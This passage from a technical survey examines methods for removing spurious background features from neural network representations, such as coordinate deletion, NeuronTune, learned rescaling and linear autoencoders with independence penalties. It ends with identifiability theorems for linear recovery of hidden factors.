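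The score has some weaknesses even with perfect masks. It measures whether a coordinate responds to background pixels, not whether it distinguishes water from land. A coordinate that responds equally to lakes and forests would get a low score even though it can't mislead the classifier. The score also grows with the overall size of a coordinate's response. A coordinate with average contributions of 1.2 from the bird and 1.0 from the background ranks above one with 0.1 and 0, even though the second is much purer.

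After ranking the coordinates, Darbinyan and colleagues kept the top N and fitted an unpenalized logistic regression. They used the ordinary, unbalanced training set, which DFR does not, so any improvement had to come from the choice of coordinates. To estimate how well the same kind of classifier could do without the spurious correlation, they also trained and tested it on separate parts of the test set, where the backgrounds are balanced. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with N in brackets.

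| Backbone | All coordinates | Top-scoring coordinates | Top-scoring after random rotation | All coordinates, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2 | 67.7 (100) | 55.8 (300) | 82.9 |
| RegNetY | 83.5 | 88.0 (350) | 85.6 (350) | 94.1 |
| DINOv2 | 88.5 | 79.8 (100) | 76.6 (100) | 94.6 |
| DINOv2 | 88.5 | 88.6 (700) | 89.2 (700) | 94.6 |

On ResNet-50, deleting 95% of the coordinates raised worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points and average accuracy from 83.1% to 88.0%. Keeping up to about 260 coordinates still helped. On RegNetY, which has 7,392 coordinates, keeping 350 raised worst-group accuracy by 4.5 points, and the benefit lasted up to at least 1,000 coordinates. These gains closed about a third of the gap to balanced training for ResNet-50 and about two fifths for RegNetY.

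On DINOv2, keeping the 100 top-scoring coordinates lowered worst-group accuracy by almost nine points, while keeping 700, nearly all of them, had no effect. The scores also varied less between coordinates than on ResNet-50. Darbinyan and colleagues conclude that DINOv2's coordinates probably mix the spurious feature with other information.

### The rotation test

Some of the improvement could come from fitting fewer weights. RegNetY has more coordinates than Waterbirds has training images, so an unpenalised classifier can easily overfit. Darbinyan and colleagues tested whether the coordinate axes themselves matter by multiplying z by a random rotation matrix, scoring the new coordinates, and again keeping the best ones.

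Rotating a representation preserves the information a linear probe can recover but changes what is lost when a coordinate is deleted. If a representation stores the bird and the background as z = (c, s), deleting the second coordinate removes only the background. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives coordinates proportional to c + s and c − s, as in the earlier example, and deleting either one leaves a mix of bird and background. If the features were already scattered across the axes, a random rotation would make little difference to the effect of deleting coordinates.

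Rotating the coordinates made a large difference on ResNet-50. Selecting from the rotated coordinates gave clearly lower worst-group accuracy than selecting from the original ones for N up to about 250. With N = 300, the rotated coordinates reached 55.8%, still below the 60.2% for all coordinates. The original axes of ResNet-50 therefore separate bird from background to some extent.

The evidence for RegNetY is weaker, because rotation clearly lowered accuracy only up to about 150 coordinates. With 350, the rotated version reached 85.6%, still above the 83.5% for the full representation, so roughly half of the 4.5-point gain may have little to do with the original axes. On DINOv2, rotation made a small difference with 100 coordinates and none with 700, as one would expect if no set of axes is special. This fits the argument about residual streams, but DINOv2 also differs from the other two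 networks in that it was trained without labels.

Darbinyan and colleagues describe the representations of the two convolutional networks as relatively axis-aligned, but not enough for deleting coordinates to remove the spurious feature. They therefore looked for better axes with a learned linear map. They also warn that other ways of fitting the classifier, such as stochastic gradient descent with early stopping, can give higher worst-group accuracy, so the size of these gains may depend on the fitting method.

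### Separate groups of neurons

Darbinyan and colleagues used networks never trained on Waterbirds, but training on a task with a spurious correlation might divide the neurons between the two features. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied this with artificial strings of +1s and −1s. One set of positions determines the label through a complicated rule. Another set follows a simpler rule, whose result matches the label in a fraction λ of the examples.

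Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 neurons on such strings. Some neurons soon developed large weights on the spurious positions and kept them, while others gradually developed large weights on the core positions. Retraining the last layer on balanced data then worked much like dropping coordinates in these networks. The average weight on core neurons rose from 1.6 times that on spurious neurons to 57 times in one task, and from 1.8 to 17 times in another.

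They looked for the same division in networks trained on images. They fitted two separate last layers, one to predict the core feature and one to predict the spurious feature, then listed the neurons with weights above a threshold in each.

| Dataset | Neurons for core feature | Neurons for spurious feature | In both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 |
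| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 |

Removing the shared neurons had little effect. On Waterbirds, the score (the share of correct predictions minus the share of wrong ones) fell from 0.834 to 0.779 for predicting the bird and from 0.826 to 0.816 for predicting the background. This means accuracy fell from 91.7% to about 89% for the bird and by half a percentage point for the background.

The observed overlaps are small but slightly higher than chance, so they are weaker evidence than they look for Qiu and colleagues' view that the features are disentangled in the last layer. Two lists of 135 and 72 neurons drawn at random from ResNet-50's 2,048 would share about five on average, and random lists for the other two datasets would share about three and ten. The small overlaps do rule out that both classifiers rely on the same few neurons. But the neurons used to predict the bird may still vary with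 the background, because a classifier can give little weight to a neuron even if the background changes its value a great deal.

Qiu and colleagues also describe conditions that may prevent a clean division. In a small network, the spurious feature can occupy so many neurons that the network never learns the core feature. A strong correlation also slows the learning of the core feature. Once the network has learned the spurious feature as well as it can, the gradient toward the core feature shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) of its normal size, which is 19% at a correlation of λ = 95%. Their theory explains why a neuron devoted to the spurious feature tends to stay that way, but it assumes that the network has already split into two parts, and they have not proved that the parts stay separate.

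Sorting neurons also requires data in which the spurious and core features can be separated. In the artificial strings, the two features occupy different positions. In MultiNLI, however, removing a negative word can change the meaning of the sentence and therefore the correct label, so no selection of neurons could remove all information about such a word without also losing part of the core feature.

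### Dropping coordinates without group labels

Bird masks are rarely available, so later work has looked for ways to choose which coordinates to drop without them. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) uses the classifier's mistakes. A classifier trained on Waterbirds makes most of its errors on landbirds over water and waterbirds over land. Therefore, within the landbird class, a coordinate that is more active in the misclassified images is probably responding to water.

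For each class y and coordinate i, their score is

$$
\delta_i^{y}=\operatorname{median}\big(|z_i|\ \text{in misclassified images}\big)-\operatorname{median}\big(|z_i|\ \text{in correctly classified images}\big).
$$

If the score is above zero for any class, NeuronTune sets the coordinate to zero for all classes. It then retrains the last layer on the original training set, sampling equally from each class, and repeats the two steps. The method needs class labels but no group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ordinary training, for the same retraining with no coordinates set to zero, and for the full method. The experiments used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text.

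| Dataset | Ordinary training | Retraining only | NeuronTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 82.7 | 92.2 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 53.9 | 83.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 63.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 81.5 | 82.4 |

Dropping coordinates accounts for about four fifths of the gain on CelebA and about half of it on Waterbirds, but very little on CivilComments. When Zheng and colleagues used half the validation set to choose coordinates and the other half to retrain the last layer, the result on CelebA rose to 87.3%, close to what DFR achieves with group labels.

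The results depend heavily on which data is used to find the mistakes. When the mistakes came from training images instead of validation images, worst-group accuracy was only 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the network has memorised patterns in its training data. The Waterbirds validation set also has balanced backgrounds, so it contains many more of the informative mistakes. A user without such data could expect a smaller benefit.

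Zheng and colleagues write that a coordinate typically represents a mixture of core and spurious attributes, and they don't claim that these results show the features are axis-aligned. They found that the coordinates NeuronTune kept for landbirds responded to land backgrounds as well as to parts of the bird. The method had removed many water coordinates but left much of the background information in place.

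NeuronTune's theory supports the same conclusion, using a linear network in which the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature. At a correlation of 95%, ordinary training gives the core feature a weight of about 0.1 and the spurious feature about 0.9. NeuronTune raises the core weight to about 0.9 but leaves the spurious weight unchanged. In a minority example, the two features then roughly cancel, whereas before the spurious one dominated. But the proof assumes that every coordinate responds about equally to both features. Taken literally, this would give the two features equal weight before NeuronTune as well, which conflicts with the starting weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The experiments therefore support the method better than the theory does.

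Zheng and colleagues also tried shrinking the selected coordinates on CelebA instead of deleting them. Multiplying them by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 gave worst-group accuracies between 71.5% and 73.1%, compared with 73.0% for leaving them unchanged and 87.3% for setting them to zero. A last-layer weight five times as large can offset shrinking a coordinate to one fifth of its size, so the information is removed only when the factor is exactly zero.

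### Shrinking each coordinate by a learned amount

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) learn a separate factor for each coordinate. Their four-step method also works without group labels.

1. Compute the average representation of each class. Treat an example as a minority example if it lies closer to the average of another class than to that of its own.
2. Average the minority and majority examples of each class separately, and take the midpoint of the two averages. This estimates where the centre of the class would be if the spurious feature were balanced.
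3. Learn a factor wᵢ and an offset bᵢ for each coordinate that move the examples of every class as close as possible to that class's estimated centre.
4. Retrain the classifier on the transformed representations, drawing equally from the two kinds of examples.

The transformation in step 3 is

$$
t(z)_i=w_i\,(z_i-b_i)+b_i .
$$

Apart from a constant shift, this multiplies z by a diagonal matrix with the factors wᵢ on the diagonal, so each new coordinate depends on only one old coordinate. A factor of 1 leaves a coordinate unchanged, and a factor of 0 replaces it with a constant, which effectively deletes it.

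Li and colleagues justify the method with a model in which the representation is (Ba, y, noise). The label y and the spurious attribute a are each +1 or −1, and B is the strength of the spurious feature. The ideal transformation keeps the y coordinate and multiplies all the others by zero. This model assumes that the features are axis-aligned, which is in doubt for real networks.

Step 1 works in the model only if the spurious feature is strong enough. When a agrees with y in a share ρ of the examples, the condition simplifies to

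$$
B^2(2\rho-1)>1 .
$$

At a correlation of 95%, the spurious feature need only be slightly stronger than the core one (B above about 1.05). At 60%, it must be more than twice as strong. Li and colleagues list weak spurious features as a limitation. They also learn the transformation from validation data, and in the Waterbirds validation set, background and bird type are unrelated, so 2ρ − 1 is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

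The method still performs well. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 91.1% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 84.3% on CelebA, from 68.1% to 73.1% on MultiNLI and from 57.1% to 79.5% on CivilComments. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, it rose from 31.2% to 70.2%, while group DRO, which needs group labels, reached 74.5%.

Some of the benefit comes from the balanced sampling in step 4. On Waterbirds, balanced sampling without the transformation reached 86.9%, the transformation without balanced sampling reached 87.9%, and the two together reached 91.4%. The factors still contain useful information about the coordinates, since deleting the coordinates with the lowest factors gave higher accuracy than deleting the same share at random.

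Most of these experiments used old networks, ResNet-50 and BERT, that were first trained on the biased data. Li and colleagues also report a rise from 67.1% to 89.1% on Waterbirds for a small vision transformer. Balanced sampling could explain much of that gain too, though it might still suggest that the coordinates of transformers can be sorted. Li and colleagues' result does not contradict the one on DINOv2, where Darbinyan and colleagues changed only the coordinates.

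### What a diagonal map cannot undo

Suppose that the bird moves the representation along a vector u and the background moves it along a vector v:

$$
z=c\,u+s\,v+\text{other features}.
$$

A diagonal map D turns c·u + s·v into c·Du + s·Dv. To remove the background completely, D must set to zero every coordinate where v is nonzero, so the bird remains only in coordinates where v is zero. A general linear map can remove the background and keep the bird whenever u and v are not parallel.

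In the earlier example with z₁ = c + s and z₂ = c − s, both coordinates contain the background, so a diagonal map can remove it only by setting both to zero. Assuming that bird and background pixels contribute equally, the attribution score of Darbinyan and colleagues would be about the same for both coordinates, so it could not be used to sort them. In the method of Li and colleagues, the estimated class centres would be (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the best factor for both coordinates would be one half, which would halve the features but leave them mixed in the same proportions.

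NeuronTune would delete the wrong coordinate. Suppose the initial classifier follows the background and so misclassifies both minority groups. In those groups z₁ is 0 and z₂ is +2 or −2, while in the majority groups z₁ is +2 or −2 and z₂ is 0. The score is therefore −2 for z₁ and +2 for z₂. NeuronTune would keep z₁, which cannot distinguish the two minority groups from each other, and delete z₂, which is needed to cancel the background.

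Real networks are less extreme, because the ratio of bird to background differs between coordinates. Dropping the coordinates with the lowest ratios raises the ratio in the remaining representation, which would explain the gains on ResNet-50. But a diagonal map can't change the ratio within any coordinate, so the overall ratio can't exceed that of the best coordinates. Dropping coordinates also discards information about the bird. On DINOv2, where the scores differ less, deletion mostly discards this information and does little to raise the ratio.

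Le and colleagues found neurons in their skin-lesion network that respond to the lesion when an image has no patch, but to the patch when it has one. A diagonal map also can't remove such a neuron's response to the patch without losing what the neuron encodes about lesions in images without a patch.

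## The view that a learned linear map undoes the mixing

A full matrix can add and subtract coordinates as well as rescale them, which is all a diagonal map can do. Darbinyan and colleagues turned to full matrices when deleting coordinates left much of the background information in place. They reasoned that the network may have mixed the bird and the background linearly, since both can be read linearly from z. If so, a second linear map could unmix them.

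More recent evidence suggests that networks spread attributes over many coordinates. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) examined a method that replaces the 100 coordinates most related to a person's race, gender or age in the 512-coordinate representations of a vision-language model. This lowered the accuracy of linear probes trained on the vectors by less than 1%. The attributes clearly weren't confined to those 100 coordinates, but it doesn't follow that a matrix could remove them and leave everything else intact.

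A linear map also cannot always separate two features that are both readable, as the earlier example with the value −3 for landbirds on land showed. Separation works best when z is close to a sum of a bird part and a background part. Zaazou and Thomas found that this holds only roughly for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet labels. They measured an additivity score of 0.66 for a ConvNeXt trained this way, against 0.79 for a CLIP ConvNeXt. So the hypothesis is plausible for a network like ResNet-50 but needs testing.

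### A linear autoencoder with three parts

An autoencoder is a model that turns its input into a code and then tries to rebuild the input from the code. The one that Darbinyan and colleagues use is linear throughout and has three components:

1. An encoder, the matrix A, turns z into a label part, a spurious part and a residual.
2. One linear predictor guesses the bird type from the label part, and another guesses the background from the spurious part.
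3. A linear decoder, the matrix B, tries to rebuild z from all three parts.

Training adjusts all of these together to minimise

$$
\mathrm{CE}_{\text{bird}}(z_{\text{label}})+\mathrm{CE}_{\text{background}}(z_{\text{spurious}})+10\,\lVert z-BAz\rVert^2+50\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z_{\text{label}},z_{\text{spurious}}).
$$

The two CE terms are cross-entropies, the same kind of loss as in DFR's logistic regression. The third term penalises errors in rebuilding z, so the encoder can't freely discard information the two predictors don't use. The residual has no predictor and is meant to hold that information.

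These three terms alone would not separate the two features. Suppose the label part is 2c + s and the spurious part is c + 2s, where c is the bird and s the background, as before. The sign of the label part always gives the bird, the sign of the spurious part always gives the background, and the decoder can recover c and s exactly. Yet each part contains both features, and only the fourth term can distinguish this encoding from the pair (c, s).

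The fourth term is an independence penalty, which Darbinyan and colleagues take from *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning* (2019). Its method splits an input into two embeddings, one that predicts the label and one that only helps to reconstruct the input, and penalises dependence between them. The three-part version adds a predictor for the background, so, unlike DFR, it needs a background label for every training image.

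### What the independence penalty measures

HSIC stands for Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, a measure of dependence that Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, introduced. It works by comparing pairs of images. For each pair, one computes how similar the two label parts are and how similar the two spurious parts are. If pairs with similar label parts also tend to have similar spurious parts, the two parts share information and HSIC is high. For n images,

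$$
\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\operatorname{tr}(KHLH),
$$

where K holds the similarities between label parts, L holds those between spurious parts, and H subtracts averages.

The result depends on the *kernel*, the function that measures similarity. With the simplest kernel, the dot product, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every coordinate of one part and every coordinate of the other, as *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) explains. A value of zero then means the parts are uncorrelated, though they could still depend on each other nonlinearly. With a Gaussian kernel, where similarity falls off smoothly with distance, HSIC is zero (given unlimited data) only if the parts are independent.

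In the example, with equal groups and the dot-product kernel, the covariance between 2c + s and c + 2s is 4, so HSIC is 16 and the weighted penalty is 800. For the clean pair, c and s, the penalty is zero.

That only works if the groups are balanced. In the Waterbirds training set, bird type and background have a correlation of 0.87, so even a perfect separation would have a high HSIC. For parts equal to c and s, the weighted penalty would be about 21, while assigning equal probability to both labels would give a cross-entropy of 0.69. The encoder could lower the total loss by choosing a worse label part, such as c − 0.84s. Subtracting the background term makes this part uncorrelated with s in the biased training data, but it would be negatively correlated with s if the groups were balanced.

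Darbinyan and colleagues therefore upsample the smaller groups, repeating their images until bird type no longer predicts the background, so a correct split has no penalty. But upsampling adds no new information. Each of the 56 waterbirds on land has to appear about 62 times to match the 3,498 landbirds on land, and an encoder with so many weights could easily learn peculiarities of those 56 images.

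The penalty also has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the scale of the label part. Dividing that part by ten and multiplying the weights applied to it by ten leaves the first three terms of the loss unchanged but cuts the dot-product HSIC by a factor of 100. Unless something fixes the scale, a small penalty need not mean that the parts are nearly independent. Second, the penalty compares the label part with the spurious part, not with the background itself. If the spurious part holds only some of the background information, the label part can contain the rest without adding to the penalty.

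### Results

After training the autoencoder, Darbinyan and colleagues fitted an unpenalised logistic regression to different parts of the encoding, as they had with subsets of coordinates. The table gives the regressions' worst-group accuracies for ResNet-50. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most and ranks them by variance.

| Input to the classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
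|---|---|
| Original vector z | 60.2 |
| Principal components of z | 51.3 |
| Label part | 78.7 |
| First 20 principal components of the label part | 81.7 |
| Original vector z, fitted to balanced data | 82.9 ± 3.9 |

The last row is the same balanced-data estimate as in the coordinate experiments, and it serves as a ceiling. The label part closes about four fifths of the gap between 60.2% and this ceiling, and its first 20 components alone close nearly all of it. Deleting coordinates closed only a third of the gap.

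Given the spread of 3.9 points, 81.7% is indistinguishable from the ceiling, and 78.7% is only just outside that spread. The two results also differ by only three percentage points, or about 19 of 642 test images if waterbirds on land are the worst group.

PCA lowers accuracy on z but raises it on the label part because it keeps the directions that vary most, regardless of what they encode. Suppose the network encodes the background three times as strongly as the bird, so that z = (c, 3s). With equally many birds of each type and a correlation of 95%, the first principal component is about 0.3c + 2.9s. Its sign always matches the background, so a classifier that used only this component would get both minority groups wrong, even though z encodes the bird perfectly.

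Su, Knowles and Rabadan (2024), in *Disentangling Interpretable Factors with Supervised Independent Subspace Principal Component Analysis*, found the same problem in simulated data. They generated three pairs of hidden variables and mixed them linearly into 20 coordinates. When they used PCA to look for one pair, the result mostly reflected another pair that varied more.

In the label part, the encoder has made the bird feature c large and the background feature s small. If the label part is (2c, 0.2s), its first principal component is about 1.99c + 0.02s. A classifier given both coordinates could recover the background by putting a large weight on the second, but a classifier given only the first component can't. PCA therefore removes features with low variance, which helps when they encode the background and hurts when they encode the bird.

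This explanation also fits the method in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), which typically applies PCA to z, without any encoder, before looking for a spurious subspace. But its networks had been trained on the task, which presumably makes the label a larger source of variation than it is in a general-purpose ResNet-50.

Darbinyan and colleagues also tested RegNetY and DINOv2, where reaching the ceiling would add about 11 and 6 points respectively, compared with 23 for ResNet-50. DINOv2 is in principle the more interesting case, because deleting its coordinates had achieved nothing and a full matrix is the obvious next step. But a possible gain of six points is hard to measure precisely on a test set of this size. The case for linear entanglement therefore depends mostly on ResNet-50, which is older than the networks people would now choose.

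### How much of the gain comes from separation

The most puzzling result is that a classifier fitted to the full encoding, which keeps the label part, the spurious part and the residual, did about six points better than one fitted to z. Darbinyan and colleagues could not explain why. The encoding is a linear function of z, so a linear classifier on z could have used the same weighted sums.

The label part improves on z by 18.5 points. If the unexplained effect contributes six of them, dropping the spurious part and the residual accounts for around 12. That is still a substantial gain, but a linear map can evidently raise worst-group accuracy without removing any background. Whitening, which uses no group labels, is another example. Holstege and colleagues found that it significantly improved ordinary linear probes on Waterbirds and CelebA, though not on MultiNLI.

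Even the remaining 12 points don't show that the encoder separated the features. A classifier using a label part of 2c + s would also get every bird right, although the background would still be partly readable from that label part, as shown earlier. A more direct test would check whether a probe can still predict the background from the label part on balanced data.

#### The missing control

A good bird detector is a realistic alternative because the first term of the encoder's loss already fits a linear predictor of bird type to group-balanced data, which is roughly what DFR does. The natural comparison is therefore a linear classifier fitted directly to z on the same upsampled images, without the decoder, the spurious part or HSIC. Darbinyan and colleagues don't include one in their table. Their 60.2% baseline comes from a classifier trained without balanced data, so the comparison mixes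 the effect of the three-part split with the effect of using group labels.

In the closest published substitute, Kirichenko and colleagues applied DFR to an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, without training the network itself on Waterbirds, and got 88.7% accuracy on the worst group, with a spread of 0.4. This is seven points above the best autoencoder result and almost six above the estimated ceiling. An ordinary linear classifier on ResNet-50 features can therefore exceed the supposed ceiling without any unmixing.

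But the two experiments aren't directly comparable. DFR had 133 waterbirds on land to learn from, while the autoencoder had 56. DFR also uses an ℓ1 penalty, which added about five points on a network trained on Waterbirds. If the penalty adds as much here, DFR without it would reach about 83.5%, close to the ceiling of 82.9%. The ceiling is probably the limit for unpenalised logistic regression, not for linear classifiers in general.

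The result of the missing control is hard to predict. Kirichenko and colleagues warn that upsampling small groups works much worse than discarding images from the large ones. This is expected for an unpenalised classifier if some weighted sum of the 2,048 coordinates fits all 4,795 training images, which is plausible. Logistic regression then moves toward the separating boundary with the widest margin, and repeating an image doesn't change that boundary. In that case, the control might score not much above 60%.

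Such a result would favour the autoencoder but wouldn't show why it helped. It could have separated the features, or its extra loss terms could have acted as a penalty that stopped the label predictor from overfitting. Distinguishing these explanations would require training the direct classifier on the same upsampled images with a well-tuned penalty. If that classifier also reached about 80%, the three-part split would have added little to accuracy, though it might still be useful for deleting the background and reusing the rest.

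#### Twenty components, one dataset

Darbinyan and colleagues give no rule for choosing 20 principal components. If they chose that number after comparing test results, 81.7% somewhat overestimates how well the method would do on new data. The label part's 78.7% doesn't depend on the number of components.

A deeper problem with applying PCA here is that the first three terms of the loss do not determine the principal components. If the coordinates within the label part are mixed or rescaled, and the predictor and decoder are adjusted to compensate, these terms stay the same, but the principal components change because they depend on how large each direction is. Which directions count as the first 20 may therefore depend partly on the random starting weights and on when training stopped. Repeating the experiment with several random seeds would show whether this matters.

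The experiment, from a 2023 workshop paper by Darbinyan and colleagues, is also small and used only Waterbirds. Nobody seems to have repeated it on CelebA, where hair colour and gender appear in much of the same region of the image. Later work has developed similar decompositions, mostly for other purposes.

### Later ways of splitting a representation

The closest relative is the method of Su and colleagues, sisPCA. It looks for one subspace per known attribute and can add another for everything else. With dot-product kernels it is equivalent to a linear autoencoder with extra penalties. It chooses matrices Uⱼ to maximise

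$$
\sum_j \mathrm{HSIC}(XU_j,\,Y_j)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{HSIC}(XU_i,\,XU_j),
$$

where X is the data and Yⱼ is the j-th attribute. The first sum rewards each subspace for depending on its own attribute, so HSIC here replaces the cross-entropies as well as acting as the penalty. The columns of each Uⱼ must have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other, which closes the loophole of shrinking a part to lower its penalty.

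On the simulated data with three pairs of hidden numbers, sisPCA separated the pairs much better than PCA did, including the pair for which it had no labels, although one direction of the unlabelled subspace still contained some information about a labelled pair. This is good evidence that such a method can undo mixing that is linear. Su and colleagues applied it to medical and biological data, such as gene activity in malaria-infected cells, and not to representations of photographs, so the results don't show whether the mixing in ResNet-50 is linear.

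They also describe how a split into labelled and unlabelled parts can fail. The objective rewards each labelled subspace both for matching its attribute and for capturing large variations in the data, so variation that belongs in the unlabelled part can end up in a labelled one. The autoencoder of Darbinyan and colleagues has a similar weakness, because its reconstruction term doesn't depend on which part stores the information. Information about the light or the bird's pose could end up in the label part, which would be harmless on Waterbirds but not if the light were correlated with the label.

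*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) estimates a spurious and a core subspace together, and replaces the independence penalty with a requirement that the two be perpendicular. Perpendicular subspaces can still hold correlated information, so this requirement is compatible with the 95% correlation in the training set and doesn't need upsampling. But it is restrictive if the network represents the two features along directions that aren't perpendicular. In the earlier example with writing directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), no two perpendicular subspaces could contain one direction each.

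Methods that don't use background labels have a different problem. *H-SPLID* (2025) divides a latent space into a salient part, which is meant to hold what identifies the class, and a non-salient part for things like the background. One of its penalties is the HSIC between the class label and the non-salient part, which discourages that part from containing information about the label. In data like Waterbirds, the background predicts the bird 95% of the time, so it carries information about the label, and the penalty could push it toward the salient part. Another penalty limits how much the salient part depends on the input, but it doesn't distinguish spurious features from core ones when both are predictive.

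The residual can hold useful information as well as irrelevant detail. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) splits representations into one subspace for each of two tasks plus a residual that only the reconstruction loss preserves. In an experiment with motion and colour, deleting the motion subspace left scores of 0.51 for motion and 0.84 for colour, and deleting the colour subspace left 0.85 for motion and 0.56 for colour, so each subspace was fairly specific to its task. Deleting the residual, however, left both scores at about 0.72. In another experiment, on image content and category, the residual was better than either task subspace for finding images in the same style.

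Something similar may be true of Waterbirds. If the residual holds information that helps predict both bird and background, then a classifier that uses only the label part loses some information about the bird, and adding the residual may bring back some information about the background. That would limit any three-part split, even one with a perfectly clean label part.

Chew and Wang come closest to testing a learned map on a different dataset, and their result is discouraging. On Dominoes images, the core part's share of the change in a convolutional network's predictions was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% after DFR. Adding a fully connected layer before the last layer and training both on balanced data raised the share only to 83.0%, a gain over DFR about as large as the spread between runs.

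Their extra layer had neither an independence penalty nor labels for the digit, so this isn't a fair test of the three-part autoencoder. If there is no activation function between the two layers, the extra layer doesn't make the classifier more powerful either, because two linear layers in a row compute a single weighted sum. The result still suggests that adding a trainable matrix is not enough by itself. Any advantage of the autoencoder would have to come from the other terms in its loss.

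## When theory guarantees that a linear map can separate the features

The autoencoder experiments assume that the network mixed the bird and the background linearly. But a deep network is a nonlinear function, and it could mix two features in a way that no matrix can undo. The main reason to expect linear mixing is a set of theorems on *identifiability*, which give conditions under which a trained network must recover the hidden factors behind its images up to some simple transformation.

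In these theorems, a list of numbers f, the *factors*, describes everything that varies between scenes, such as the kind of bird, its position and the background. An unknown process turns the factors into an image, and the network turns the image into the representation z. If

$$z=Mf$$

for some matrix M, the network has undone everything nonlinear about the image and left only a linear mixture. Each column of M is the direction along which the network writes one factor. Another matrix can recover the factors if M is *left-invertible*, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many coordinates as factors.

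### What contrastive learning recovers

The best-known result concerns *contrastive learning*, which trains a network without labels. The network receives pairs of related images, usually two altered versions of one photograph, and learns to give them similar representations while keeping those of unrelated images apart. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, studied a widely used family of contrastive losses called InfoNCE. They make four main assumptions:

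- Different factors always produce different images, so nothing about the factors is lost.
- The factor vector has length 1, and all its directions are equally common.
- Within a pair, the factors f′ of the second image cluster around the factors f of the first, with a density proportional to exp(κ f·f′). The spread is therefore the same in every direction.
- The representation has a fixed length and as many coordinates as there are factors, and training reaches the lowest possible loss with unlimited data.

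Under these assumptions, z equals Rf times a constant, where R is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. In the proof, the loss with unlimited data becomes a cross-entropy between the true distribution of pairs and the one implied by the network's dot products z·z′. This cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions match, which requires z·z′ to be proportional to f·f′ for every pair. The network must then preserve all angles between factor vectors, and on a sphere only rotations and reflections do that.

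In simulations with ten factors, a linear regression on the representation explained 99.4% of the variance in the true factors. It still explained over 98% when Zimmermann and colleagues violated the assumptions about how the factors and pairs are distributed. They then rendered pictures of a 3D object with ten known factors, including its position, colour and lighting. In the table, linear recovery is the percentage of variance explained by a linear regression, and single-coordinate recovery is the average correlation, also in per cent, between each factor and its best-matching coordinate.

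| How the two images of a pair differ | Allowed values of z | Linear recovery | Single-coordinate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in the factors | box | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| Gaussian noise in the factors | unbounded | 96.4 | 54.9 |
| Gaussian noise in the factors | sphere | 65.7 | 42.4 |
| ordinary image alterations | sphere | 45.5 | 46.3 |

The first two rows show the difference between axis-aligned and linearly entangled representations. A linear map recovers the factors equally well in both, but each coordinate matches one factor only in the first. The box's corners single out its axes, whereas an unbounded space with Gaussian noise looks the same after any rotation.

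The last row is closest to ordinary practice, and its result is much less encouraging. Much of the drop occurs because the true factors fill a box while the representation has to lie on a sphere. Replacing controlled noise with the usual random crops and colour changes lowers the result by another 20 points. In *InfoNCE*, Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) tested a modified loss that lets some factors vary more than others within a pair. It recovered the factors better than the InfoNCE loss, but gave lower classification accuracy when they combined several kinds of image alteration. So the training that best recovers the factors does not always produce the best classifiers.

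### Guarantees for other kinds of training

The InfoNCE theorem doesn't apply to the standard ResNet-50, which learns from ImageNet labels, or to DINOv2, which learns to match the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself. For networks trained on labels, *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) showed that under certain conditions two networks trained on the same task learn representations that differ only by a linear map. This is a weaker claim than the InfoNCE theorem, because both networks could distort the true factors in the same nonlinear way.

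Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved the stronger claim for ordinary classification. They assume that the factors of each class cluster around a class vector and that the class vectors span the space of factors. The second assumption requires more classes than factors. In simulations with 100 classes, linear recovery was 99.8% for 5 factors and 82.1% for 20. It fell to 65.5% for 5 factors when the classes were very tightly clustered. On real photographs, linear probes on two ImageNet-trained networks predicted most of the annotated factors better than chance. This is weak evidence of linear mixing, because Kutluozen and colleagues found that probes can succeed even on an untrained network.

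The need for many classes matters for Waterbirds, which has two. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, worked out what happens when the labels depend on only some of the factors. Let n′ be the number of independent weighted sums of the factors that affect the label probabilities. If z has at least n′ coordinates, optimal training gives

$$z=Mf+\nu(f),$$

where Mf depends only on those n′ sums and the last layer ignores ν(f) completely. The loss therefore doesn't constrain ν(f), which may be nonlinear or arbitrary. If z has fewer than n′ coordinates, the optimal representation is generally nonlinear.

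With two classes, n′ is at most 1. A network trained only to tell waterbirds from landbirds would have to represent the bird type linearly, but the theorem doesn't constrain how it represents the background. ImageNet pretraining is more favourable because its 1,000 classes allow n′ to be as high as 999, though this is still below ResNet-50's 2,048 coordinates. A few of the classes are also scenes, such as "seashore" and "lakeside". The difference between water and land could therefore fall within the part that must be linear, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

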